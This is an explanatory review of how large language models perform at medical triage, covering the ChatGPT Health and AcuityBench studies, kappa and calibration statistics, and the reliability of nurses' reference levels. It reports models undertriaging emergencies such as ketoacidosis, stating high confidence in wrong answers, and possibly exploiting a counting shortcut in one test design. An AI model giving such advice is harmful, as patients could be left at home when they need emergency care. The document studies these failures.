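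*Diagnosis and Triage Performance of Contemporary Large Language Models on Short Clinical Vignettes* (Journal of Medical Systems, 2025) compared eight models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 48 written patient cases. According to the trade summary *LLMs Near Physician Diagnosis but Lag in Triage* (2025), each case was under 50 words long, and the set was divided evenly between emergencies, problems for a doctor within a day, problems for a doctor within a week, and self-care. The models gave one diagnosis and one urgency category for each case. OwnYourAI's summary of the paper puts their average accuracy at 89.8% for diagnosis and 76.8% for triage. Physicians had earlier scored 96% and 91% on the same cases. Both groups were less accurate at triage than at diagnosis, physicians by 5 percentage points and the models by 13.

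The researchers then showed each model the other 47 vignettes with their correct answers before asking about the remaining one. Diagnostic accuracy rose only slightly, to 91.7%, while triage accuracy rose to 86.2%. The examples probably taught the models where the lines between triage categories fall in this set. Extra medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because it would presumably have helped diagnosis as well. The models could also have found the answer by counting. Each category had 12 vignettes, so the one with only 11 solved cases was the correct answer. Nothing in the summaries suggests that the models did this, but the design did not rule it out.

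Both summaries describe the improvement as a trade-off, in which safer advice comes with more overtriage. The numbers suggest otherwise. The study defined overtriage as a share of the errors, and that share did rise, from 53% to 66%. But "safe" advice meant an answer that was correct or too urgent, so subtracting accuracy from safety gives overtriage as a share of all answers:

- Before the examples, safety was 89.1% and accuracy 76.8%, so 12.3% of answers were too urgent and 10.9% not urgent enough.
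- After the examples, safety was 94.5% and accuracy 86.2%, so 8.3% of answers were too urgent and 5.5% not urgent enough.

Both kinds of error became rarer. Undertriage fell faster, so overtriage made up more of what remained.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage*, a smaller study of eye emergencies, also scored models on both skills. Claude Opus 4.1 got the most diagnoses right, 35 out of 40, but had the lowest average urgency score. ChatGPT-5 got 34 right and had the best urgency score. The models differed by only a handful of cases, too few to rank them on either skill.

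### ChatGPT Health: the right disease and the wrong advice

The clearest examples of a difference between diagnostic and triage skill come from a consumer service, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results added. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for 960 answers in total. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care.

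ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home (A), seeing a doctor in the next few weeks (B), seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C) and going to the emergency department now (D). Three physicians set the reference levels from clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes, they agreed on one right answer, with these results:

| Reference level | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
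|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| B: within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The 35% and 48% in the paper's abstract are therefore accuracy rates, although some reports have called them error rates. The error rate for emergencies was 52% (33 of 64 answers).

Those 64 answers covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly high, which in an asthma attack can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately. ChatGPT Health's explanations cited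 the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. One explanation called the condition "unstable" but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The patient's heart rate of 102 and breathing rate of 22 both exceed the ESI's limits for adults, so a nurse using that scale would have had to reconsider how urgent the case was.

The errors on ketoacidosis are more informative because the diagnosis was right. One answer described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Other answers noted that the condition could get worse and gave the same advice. American diabetes guidelines treat ketoacidosis as an emergency even when it is mild. The first answer would have earned full marks on a test of diagnosis, but its advice could have left the patient at home with a condition that needs hospital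 treatment.

All five ketoacidosis errors came from the version with laboratory results. When those results were left out, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department every time. In its explanations, it cited the normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, although they did not make the condition less of an emergency. These answers show how the error can arise, but with only 16 per version, all about the same invented patient, they don't show how often it does.

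The rate of such errors depends heavily on which emergencies are tested. When a reviewer pointed out how few emergencies the test included, Ramaswamy and colleagues added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Over all six conditions, it undertriaged in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. They suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how the illness will progress. That is plausible, and triage nurses have to make this kind of judgement, but the evidence comes from two evolving illnesses, one of which caused most of the errors.

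### What playing down the symptoms did

Many accounts of the study also mention an odds ratio of 11.7 for cases where friends or family minimised the symptoms. This figure applies only to the borderline vignettes, for which the physicians had accepted two neighbouring levels. The answer differed from the vignette's baseline answer in 13.3% of cases with a minimising remark and 3.3% without one, a fourfold difference. The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds instead of percentages, and because the statistical model compares answers within the same vignette. Its confidence interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6.

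The remark mostly moved answers between two acceptable levels, so it was less dangerous than the odds ratio might suggest. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent, and only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. Among the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or an emergency department, undertriage was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

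ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not help identify its errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and among answers to the same vignette it did not predict accuracy. The same problem appears in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes that contained every fact needed to choose a level. The chatbots gave high confidence 96% of the time, including for all 23 answers that undertriaged an emergency.

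Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a failure in a separate safeguard, a banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. In one scenario, where the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. In a follow-up with seven such scenarios in two versions each, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes, with no consistent relation to how serious the risk was.

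### Critics of the test

Reviewers raised several of the main objections to the ChatGPT Health paper before publication, according to its published peer-review file. One doubted that tidy vignettes written by clinicians resemble what people type, and thought someone in a real emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Another objected that real users do not make the system choose one of four letters, and suggested letting it answer freely and having physicians grade the reply. The same reviewer noted that the 16 conditions had barely changed the answers, so the system had not really faced 960 separate tests.

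Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible, but listed them as a limitation. They argued that complete, well-organised vignettes probably make the task easier, so the error rates are a lower bound. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised trial that supports this argument. An LLM working alone gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice, but its accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public supplied the information.

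*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) extends the objection about letters, arguing that models behave differently when they pick from options than when they write freely. The ChatGPT Health prompt told the system to use only the information in the message, to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first, and to state its confidence as a percentage. The paper cites evidence from open-weight models, whose inner workings researchers can examine. In those models, internal features linked to medical content were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose the letter. The paper also reports tests of six leading models on all 60 vignettes in four formats, with the medical information held constant, and concludes that the format accounts for part of the measured failure.

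The format may well have affected the 52%, but it cannot easily explain all of it. ChatGPT Health used the same letters for the four textbook emergencies and made no errors. The letters were also consistent with the explanations. For example, a reply that says an asthma attack needs "prompt medical evaluation" and then selects C is consistent but wrong about the risk.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that people will use it to decide whether to seek care despite the disclaimer. The version they tested may no longer be current. In July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, OpenAI announced a dedicated space for medical records called Health in ChatGPT.

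### Newer models and free answers

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers newer models and free-text answers. It pooled 914 cases from five public sources, including the ChatGPT Health vignettes, online posts and patients' messages to their doctors. It used the same four levels, from home to the emergency department, and 20 emergency physicians rated the cases that didn't already have a usable level. Twelve models answered each case five times by choosing a letter and five times in ordinary conversation, and the most common level in each format counted as the model's answer. Another model, GPT-4.1, classified each conversational reply by the level it conveyed.

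On 527 cases with one clear answer, the models chose the right letter 71% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 85%. Changing the format did not close the gap:

| Model | Letter: too urgent | Letter: not urgent enough | Conversation: too urgent | Conversation: not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
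| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

In conversation, all 12 models overtriaged less and undertriaged more. When a model's level for a case differed between the two formats, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. A typical reply to an emergency opened by suggesting a call to the doctor or a visit to urgent care, and mentioned reasons to go to an emergency department only further down. Criticisms of the letter format would suggest the opposite, at least for emergencies. For minor problems, the less urgent advice was often right, and the conversational answers were more accurate.

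The result depends on how GPT-4.1 classified the replies. Its labels matched those of human labellers on 75 to 84% of a sample, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (73%). But patients may not act on a reply the way its label suggests. A frightened patient might act on the warning at the bottom of a reply classed as "see a doctor tomorrow", while another might stop reading after the first line.

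The most accurate of these models was not the safest. When the models answered by choosing a letter, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the reference less often than Claude Opus 4.7 (79% against 85%) but undertriaged about a third as often, which is the better record if undertriage does far more harm than overtriage. Gemini got less than 1% of emergencies wrong, while the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B got 34% wrong. GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health according to the ChatGPT Health researchers' log, undertriaged more than most. The 52% for ChatGPT Health therefore does not show how models in general handle emergencies.

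AcuityBench did not ask for diagnoses, so it cannot show whether the gap between diagnosis and triage has narrowed. It does include one experiment that separates understanding a case from choosing its acuity level. Linzmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the emergency physicians' ratings for 217 cases on which the physicians had disagreed widely, and asked it to identify the source of the disagreement and settle on a level. An expert clinician then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and scored GPT-5.4's account of the disagreement at least 4 out of 5 every time. The same clinician agreed with the level it chose in only 10 of the 20 cases, and with the physician panel's middle rating in only 6.

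## How is agreement on triage levels measured, and what can the score hide?

Researchers score a triage model by comparing its levels with reference levels, which come from a nurse, a physician, an expert panel or the patient's later course. The simplest score is exact agreement, the share of patients the model assigns to the reference level. A looser score, agreement within one level, also counts answers one level above or below. Both are easy to read, but a model can do well on either without distinguishing more urgent patients from less urgent ones.

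A rule that ignores the patient and always assigns level 3 can score high agreement. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reports that emergency departments at 21 hospitals in northern California assigned level 3 to 61.4% of 5.3 million adult visits. Against those levels, the rule has 61.4% exact agreement. Levels 2 and 4 account for another 37.2%, so its agreement within one level is 98.6%. If one-level errors count as correct only when they are on the urgent side, as in Gaber and colleagues' test of the Claude models, it still scores 81.1%. Yet the rule gives every level-1 and level-2 patient, 18.1% of the total, the same priority as everyone else.

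An exact-agreement figure therefore needs to be compared with the score from always choosing the most common level, which depends on the patients. In the Boston hospital records used in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), level 3 made up 54.9%. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) used a smaller selection from the same hospital, where always choosing the most common level would have been right 42% of the time. Its simple statistical model, tested on facts from simulated triage conversations, scored 59%. That is a gain over 42%, but in northern California a score of 59% would be worse than always answering "3".

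### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa (κ), which dates from 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed exact agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the model assigned levels at random while keeping the same total at each level. For each level, the proportion of cases the reference places there is multiplied by the proportion the model places there, and p_e is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

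The always-3 rule assigns level 3 to every patient, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.614 × 1 = 0.614. Its observed agreement is also 0.614, so kappa is 0 / 0.386 = 0. The main reason to prefer kappa to percentage agreement is that kappa corrects for chance agreement.

Studies often translate kappa into words, using bands from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

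| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

The bands used to label kappa values are a convention. Landis and Koch called them "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for a single example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Later writers have changed the labels. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page on kappa, uses "poor" for anything below 0.20, which Landis and Koch would mostly call "slight", and "good" where they use "substantial". It also warns that the labels give little help in judging an assessment's clinical meaning.

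### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as no better than one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa charges more for larger disagreements:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij × p_ij) / (Σ w_ij × e_ij)

In this formula, p_ij is the share of patients with reference level i and model level j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance (the reference's share of level i times the model's share of level j). The penalty, w_ij, is 0 when the levels match. Quadratic weights, which are common in triage studies, set the penalty at (i − j)², so errors of one, two and four levels get penalties of 1, 4 and 16. Linear weights use the distance between the levels, |i − j|. If every disagreement gets a penalty of 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

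There is a reasonable case for quadratic weights. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* (2026), which compared two ways of colour-coding patients before they reach hospital, argues that the score should penalise mistaking a red patient for a yellow one less than mistaking a red patient for a green one, because the error is less serious. On the ESI, however, quadratic weights give an error between levels 2 and 3 the smallest penalty of any disagreement, even when it leaves a high-risk patient waiting.

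Bergs, Verelst and colleagues (2014) trained nurses at a Belgian hospital in the ESI, then compared their answers to paper cases with the handbook's. The nurses matched the handbook 77.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.72, a linear weighted kappa of 0.84 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.92. But they got 37.8% of the level-2 cases wrong, and 99.2% of those errors were undertriage. Bergs and colleagues concluded that the usual weights had hidden clinically significant mistakes.

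They also tried a set of weights designed for triage, which gave 0.79. These weights penalize mistriage according to its severity. *Adjusting weigthed kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, by van der Wulp and van Stel, found that this approach lowers the scores of triage systems. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, makes a similar complaint about a Saudi study of the Canadian scale. The study reported a kappa of 0.871, although raw agreement was only 52 to 61% at each level.

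### Opposite errors, similar scores

Triage-specific weights help only if researchers agree on them, and most studies use the standard ones, which take no account of the direction of an error. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 180 are truly level 2, 620 level 3 and 200 level 4. Model A moves 100 of the level-3 patients up to level 2. Model B moves 100 of the level-2 patients down to level 3. Neither makes any other mistake, so both have 90% exact agreement and 100% agreement within one level. Their totals are:

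| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 180 | 620 | 200 |
| Model A | 280 | 520 | 200 |
| Model B | 80 | 720 | 200 |

The chance agreement for each model comes from multiplying down the columns, as shares of 1,000:

- Model A: p_e = (0.18 × 0.28) + (0.62 × 0.52) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.413, so κ = (0.900 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) = 0.83.
- Model B: p_e = (0.18 × 0.08) + (0.62 × 0.72) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.501, so κ = (0.900 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.80.

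For quadratic weighted kappa, every actual error is one level and costs 1, so the observed disagreement is 0.100 for both models. The expected disagreement adds up the chance shares one level apart, then four times the shares two levels apart:

- Model A, one level apart: (0.18 × 0.52) + (0.62 × 0.28) + (0.62 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.52) = 0.495. Two levels apart: (0.18 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.28) = 0.092. The total is 0.495 + 4 × 0.092 = 0.863, and κ_w = 1 − 0.100 / 0.863 = 0.88.
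- Model B, one level apart: (0.18 × 0.72) + (0.62 × 0.08) + (0.62 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.72) = 0.447. Two levels apart: (0.18 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.08) = 0.052. The total is 0.447 + 4 × 0.052 = 0.655, and κ_w = 1 − 0.100 / 0.655 = 0.85.

Model B misses 100 of the 180 high-risk patients (56%), and Model A misses none. From the kappas alone, the two models would seem nearly equal, and Model B's weighted kappa is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

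Model A's small lead has nothing to do with safety. It arises because Model B puts more patients in the largest level, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers its kappa. A third model, Model C, moves 100 of the level-4 patients up to level 3 and gets everyone else right. At worst, this keeps some people with minor problems out of the fast track, yet Model C has the same kappa (0.80) and weighted kappa (0.85) as Model B.

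Neither kappa depends on which set of levels is the reference. If the model's and the nurse's levels were swapped, every undertriage would become an overtriage, but both kappas would stay the same.

### Comparing departments

Kappa also depends on the mix of patients, so a higher kappa in one department than in another does not mean the model there is better. The University of York's page shows algebraically that, for two categories and two equally accurate raters, kappa is highest when each category holds half the cases and falls as one category comes to dominate. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the agreements were "yes" and one was "no". Rebalancing the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77, with agreement still at 88%.

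The effect is large enough to matter in triage. The table shows scores for a hypothetical model that recognises 80% of level-1 and level-2 patients and correctly gives a lower priority to 90% of everyone else. The scores cover only the decision of whether a patient is high-risk, in an invented clinic and with the patient mixes from California and Boston.

| Patients | Share in levels 1 and 2 | Exact agreement | Kappa |
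|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clinic | 5.0% | 89.5% | 0.39 |
| Northern California | 18.1% | 88.2% | 0.64 |
| Boston records | 36.6% | 86.3% | 0.70 |

The model behaves identically in all three places. Its kappa runs from "fair" to "substantial", while exact agreement moves slightly the other way.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that weighted kappa has the same weakness. Suppose a model gives the right level to 55% of patients, misses the rest by one level, and uses each level as often as the reference does. If the patients divide evenly among the five levels, the expected disagreement is 4 and quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.45 / 4 = 0.89. With the Californian mix, the expected disagreement is 0.86 because so many patients are in the middle levels, and weighted kappa drops to 0.48.

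Test sets of written vignettes often have a much larger share of emergencies than a waiting room does, so models tend to get higher kappas on them than on ordinary arrivals. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) reports published kappas for LLM triage from 0.125 to 0.899 across models, datasets and evaluation frameworks. Some of that spread must come from the choice of patients and weights, but the kappas alone don't show how much.

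*High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests using a measure called AC1 instead of kappa when a single outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, as level 3 did in California. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate gets smaller as more answers fall in one category. For the rule that always assigns level 3, the estimate is only 8%, and AC1 is 0.58. That is a respectable score for a rule that does no triage, so AC1 is a poor replacement for kappa.

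Comparing departments level by level is fairer, for instance by the share of true level-2 patients the model rated less urgent. That share does not depend on how many level-2 patients there are, although it still depends on how obvious their emergencies are. Comparing two models on the same patients avoids most of the problem.

### Calibration

A hospital may also want to know when to distrust a model's answer. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns a level if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to staff. This only works if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. ChatGPT Health would be a bad candidate because it was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

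The usual measure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then average the gaps, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

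Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers that fall into two bins. In the first bin, 600 answers have an average confidence of 95%, and 85% are correct. In the second, 400 answers have an average confidence of 65%, and 60% are correct. Then ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the gap between confidence and accuracy averages eight percentage points.

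A low ECE does not make a model useful. If the always-3 rule gave every answer a confidence of 61.4%, all its answers would fall in one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, so its ECE would be zero. But its confidence would be the same for every patient, so it would not help staff find the 18.1% in danger. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, uses both ECE and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The rule's Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving a confidence of 50%.

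A model's "confidence" score may not be the probability that its answer is right. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Ollama, the software that ran them, calculated confidence from those probabilities with a formula that changed between versions. For an answer with a probability of 90%, the old formula gives 0.63 and the new one 0.84. A hospital that used a fixed confidence threshold to decide which patients to send to staff would have sent different patients after the update.

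### What a triage study should report

No single number covers all of this, so a study of AI triage should report at least six things:

- The full five-by-five table, with reference levels in the rows and the model's levels in the columns. Readers can use it to calculate any of the agreement scores, with whatever weights they prefer, and to see the direction of the errors. It also shows the patient mix, which *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures for medical AI, advises reading alongside kappa and its confidence interval.
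- Undertriage among level-1 and level-2 patients, as a share of those patients. Model B undertriaged 10% of all patients, which sounds tolerable, but 56% of those at high risk.
- The number of level-1 patients. They were 0.6% of visits in California, so a study of 1,000 ordinary arrivals would include about six. A model that misses 39% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 5%, a study would need 59 level-1 patients without a single miss, or roughly 9,400 arrivals.
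- Calibration, for the urgent levels separately as well as overall, with an account of where the confidence figure came from.
- Repeatability, meaning whether the same description gets the same level again. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, made it one of their main outcomes. Researchers check people in the same way. For *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, some of the trainees assessed ten cases a second time after a week.
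- Invalid answers left out of the score. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* excluded answers that did not fit the required format, from 2.1% for one model to 9.6% for another. If a model is right on 62% of its valid answers but 9.6% are invalid, it gave the right level to only 56% of patients, and staff would still have had to triage the ones it left without a usable answer.

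## How reliable are the human triage levels that models are scored against?

An agreement score is only as good as the reference level the model is scored against. That level should be reliable, meaning another nurse would have given the same one, and valid, meaning it was right. A level can be reliable without being valid: if a whole department has learned to attribute a fast heart rate to anxiety, its nurses will agree with one another even when the level they give is wrong.

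### Do two nurses give the same level?

Human raters agree on the triage level of most patients. *Reliability of the emergency severity index meta-analysis* (2015) pooled 19 studies from six countries and found a kappa of 0.791. Agreement was higher for adults than for children, and higher among experts. The narrow confidence interval, 0.787 to 0.795, makes the figure look more certain than it is. The pooled studies used both weighted and unweighted kappa, and published values range from 0.46 to 0.91, according to Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018) in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*.

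Much of that range may come from the choice of statistic and raters. In *Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales*, ten experienced Canadian nurses rated 200 cases, and those using the ESI reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89. Mirhaghi and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency Severity index: Is it as Good as it Looks?*, reported 79% agreement among nurses but a kappa of only 0.54. Agreement was lower among physicians (71%, kappa 0.45) and higher among experts (85%, kappa 0.81).

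*Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* describes an early Boston study that compared triage nurses with a researcher. They gave the same level to 77% of patients and were one level apart on another 22%. A model that matched the nurses on 77% of similar patients would agree with them about as often as a second person would.

### Where the 59% comes from

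The fifth-edition handbook's figure of 59% accuracy measures how often nurses match an answer key. It comes from two studies that gave nurses written cases from older ESI teaching material.

In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) tested 69 triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals on 30 cases translated into German. The nurses could consult a printed copy of the algorithm. They matched the answer key on 59.6% of ratings, undertriaged 26.8% and overtriaged 13.6%. They got more than 70% right at levels 3 and 4, but 47.8% at level 2 and 42.8% at level 1. Years of experience made no significant difference, and 78% of the nurses felt confident in their answers.

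Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, gave similar cases to 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Accuracy was 59.2% overall, 76.4% on medium-acuity cases and 44.1% on high-acuity ones. JournalFeed's *ESI – Every Score Inaccurate*, a summary of the study, gives 27.6% undertriage and 13.2% overtriage, almost the Swiss split. (The handbook's reference list points by mistake to another 2018 paper by an overlapping team, a qualitative study of nurses' opinions in the Emirates.)

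The close agreement between two studies in four countries is good evidence that nurses do badly on these cases, but weaker evidence that they do badly with real patients. A fifth of the Swiss cases were level 1, compared with 0.6% of visits in northern California. If the Swiss nurses kept the same accuracy at each level but saw the Californian mix, they would be right about 68% of the time.

The answer key may also be at fault. In one case, a patient had chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and fever, and only one of 69 nurses gave the expected level 1. Jordi and colleagues questioned whether that patient needed an immediate lifesaving intervention. In another case, the German translation replaced the colour of a bleeding patient's stool with the ordinary word for normal stool. At least one hospital required a blood test before any psychiatric referral, so its nurses may have counted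 a resource that the key did not.

The Swiss nurses agreed with one another quite well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters). Jordi and colleagues suggest that agreement was high despite low accuracy because similar training may have taught the nurses the same mistakes, or because the cases may have been too unclear to have one right answer. They cannot tell which from their data. However, they note that accuracy was between 77% and 94% in studies where an expert rechecked the levels nurses gave to real patients.

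The Emergency Nurses Association treats the 59% as a training problem, and its *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations* (2023) announced an online course alongside the new handbook. The Swiss results give this view some support, because nurses at the two hospitals with regular refresher sessions did better on level 1. However, those were also the larger hospitals, which see more level 1 patients.

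### An audit of 5.3 million visits

Sax and colleagues used real visits rather than written cases. They checked whether each patient's triage level fitted what happened to the patient afterwards, using the same 5.3 million visits that give the Californian mix of levels. The visits took place between 2016 and 2020 at 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments, all of which used version 4 of the ESI.

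Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first ranked treatments and events by how critical they were. An immediate critical event meant, within an hour of arrival, a breathing tube, a drug from the most critical group, a transfusion, death in the department, or a move to intensive care, an operating room, a cardiac catheterisation unit or another hospital. A later critical event meant any of these after the first hour, or treatments such as a breathing mask, a second group of urgent drugs or an injected psychiatric drug. The team then wrote rules that a computer could apply to the electronic records:

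| Level the nurse gave | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | Fewer than two resources and no critical event |
| 2 | An immediate critical event | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | Any critical event | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | More than one resource, a hospital admission or any listed intervention | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, admission or listed intervention | n/a |

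The team refined the rules on more than 400 records. Pairs of clinicians then reviewed 200 more without seeing the computer's results, and agreement was 96%.

By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%. Sax and colleagues singled out the errors they considered meaningful, such as assigning level 3 or 4 to a patient who had a critical event, or level 2 or 3 to a patient who needed no resources. Meaningful undertriage occurred in about 1.1% of all visits and meaningful overtriage in about 7.0%.

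More worryingly, about a third of the patients who had a critical event were in levels 3 to 5, while nurses had put 65.9% in level 1 or 2. Those in the lower levels included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs, placed at level 4, and patients in septic shock, placed at level 3. Sax and colleagues also report that nurses undertriaged 60.9% of patients with an immediate critical event, but most of these were at level 2 instead of level 1. Only 14.1% of the group, or 4,014 people, were at level 3 or below.

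The highest undertriage rate at any hospital was 3.0 times the lowest, and the highest overtriage rate was 2.5 times the lowest. The 19% racial gap in undertriage that Basu cites comes from this audit, after adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital. Black patients also had a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage than white patients. Black men had a 41.0% higher risk of undertriage than white women. The risk of undertriage was also 36.7% higher for patients who had recently been in intensive care and 30.3% higher for those taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (a diabetes tablet that can push blood sugar too low).

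Diabetes drugs also account for much of the undertriage at level 3. Concentrated glucose was the drug given in half of the visits where a level-3 patient received an urgent drug of the second group, and more than half of those patients were on insulin or a sulfonylurea. Some may have arrived with normal blood sugar and become ill while they waited. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging such patients in the record.

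### Judging the nurse by what came later

Sax and colleagues state in a figure note that the audit's comparison "assumes exact resource and critical care needs were known at triage", but no nurse knows those exact needs at that point.

Suppose 100 people arrive with the same belly pain and the same vital signs, and 70 of them turn out to need blood tests and a scan while 30 need only blood tests. A nurse at the desk can't tell them apart, so the best choice is to give them all level 3. The audit would mark 30 as overtriaged. A mistriage rate near a third could therefore reflect poor judgement, excellent judgement of unpredictable patients, or anything in between.

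A nurse can also be marked wrong for reasonable caution. Suppose a woman's headache peaked within seconds, the nurse gives her level 2, a CT scan finds no bleeding, and she goes home with tablets. The patient used only one resource, so under the rules she was overtriaged. A health worker with a needle-stick injury who has a blood test and starts preventive tablets would also count as overtriaged, although the Emergency Nurses Association lists that injury as a reason for level 2.

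The audit's rules also miss some overtriage. A patient who used two resources and had no critical event counts as correctly triaged at level 3, level 2 or even level 1. All 1.5 million visits classed as overtriaged involved fewer than two resources, so the 28.9% overtriage rate leaves out a patient who needed a scan and blood tests and took a level-2 bed that someone else needed. The audit also counts some correctly triaged visits as overtriage, because it excluded stitches, urinary catheters and specialist consultations, which the hospitals' records did not capture reliably. For example, a cut that needs only stitches is level 4 under the ESI, but the audit classes that as overtriage.

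These problems mostly affect the overtriage figure, which is better read as how often patients used less care than their level implied. They do less to explain why a third of critically ill patients were placed at level 3 or below. Some of those patients will have deteriorated without warning, but that is a weak explanation for placing a stroke patient at level 4.

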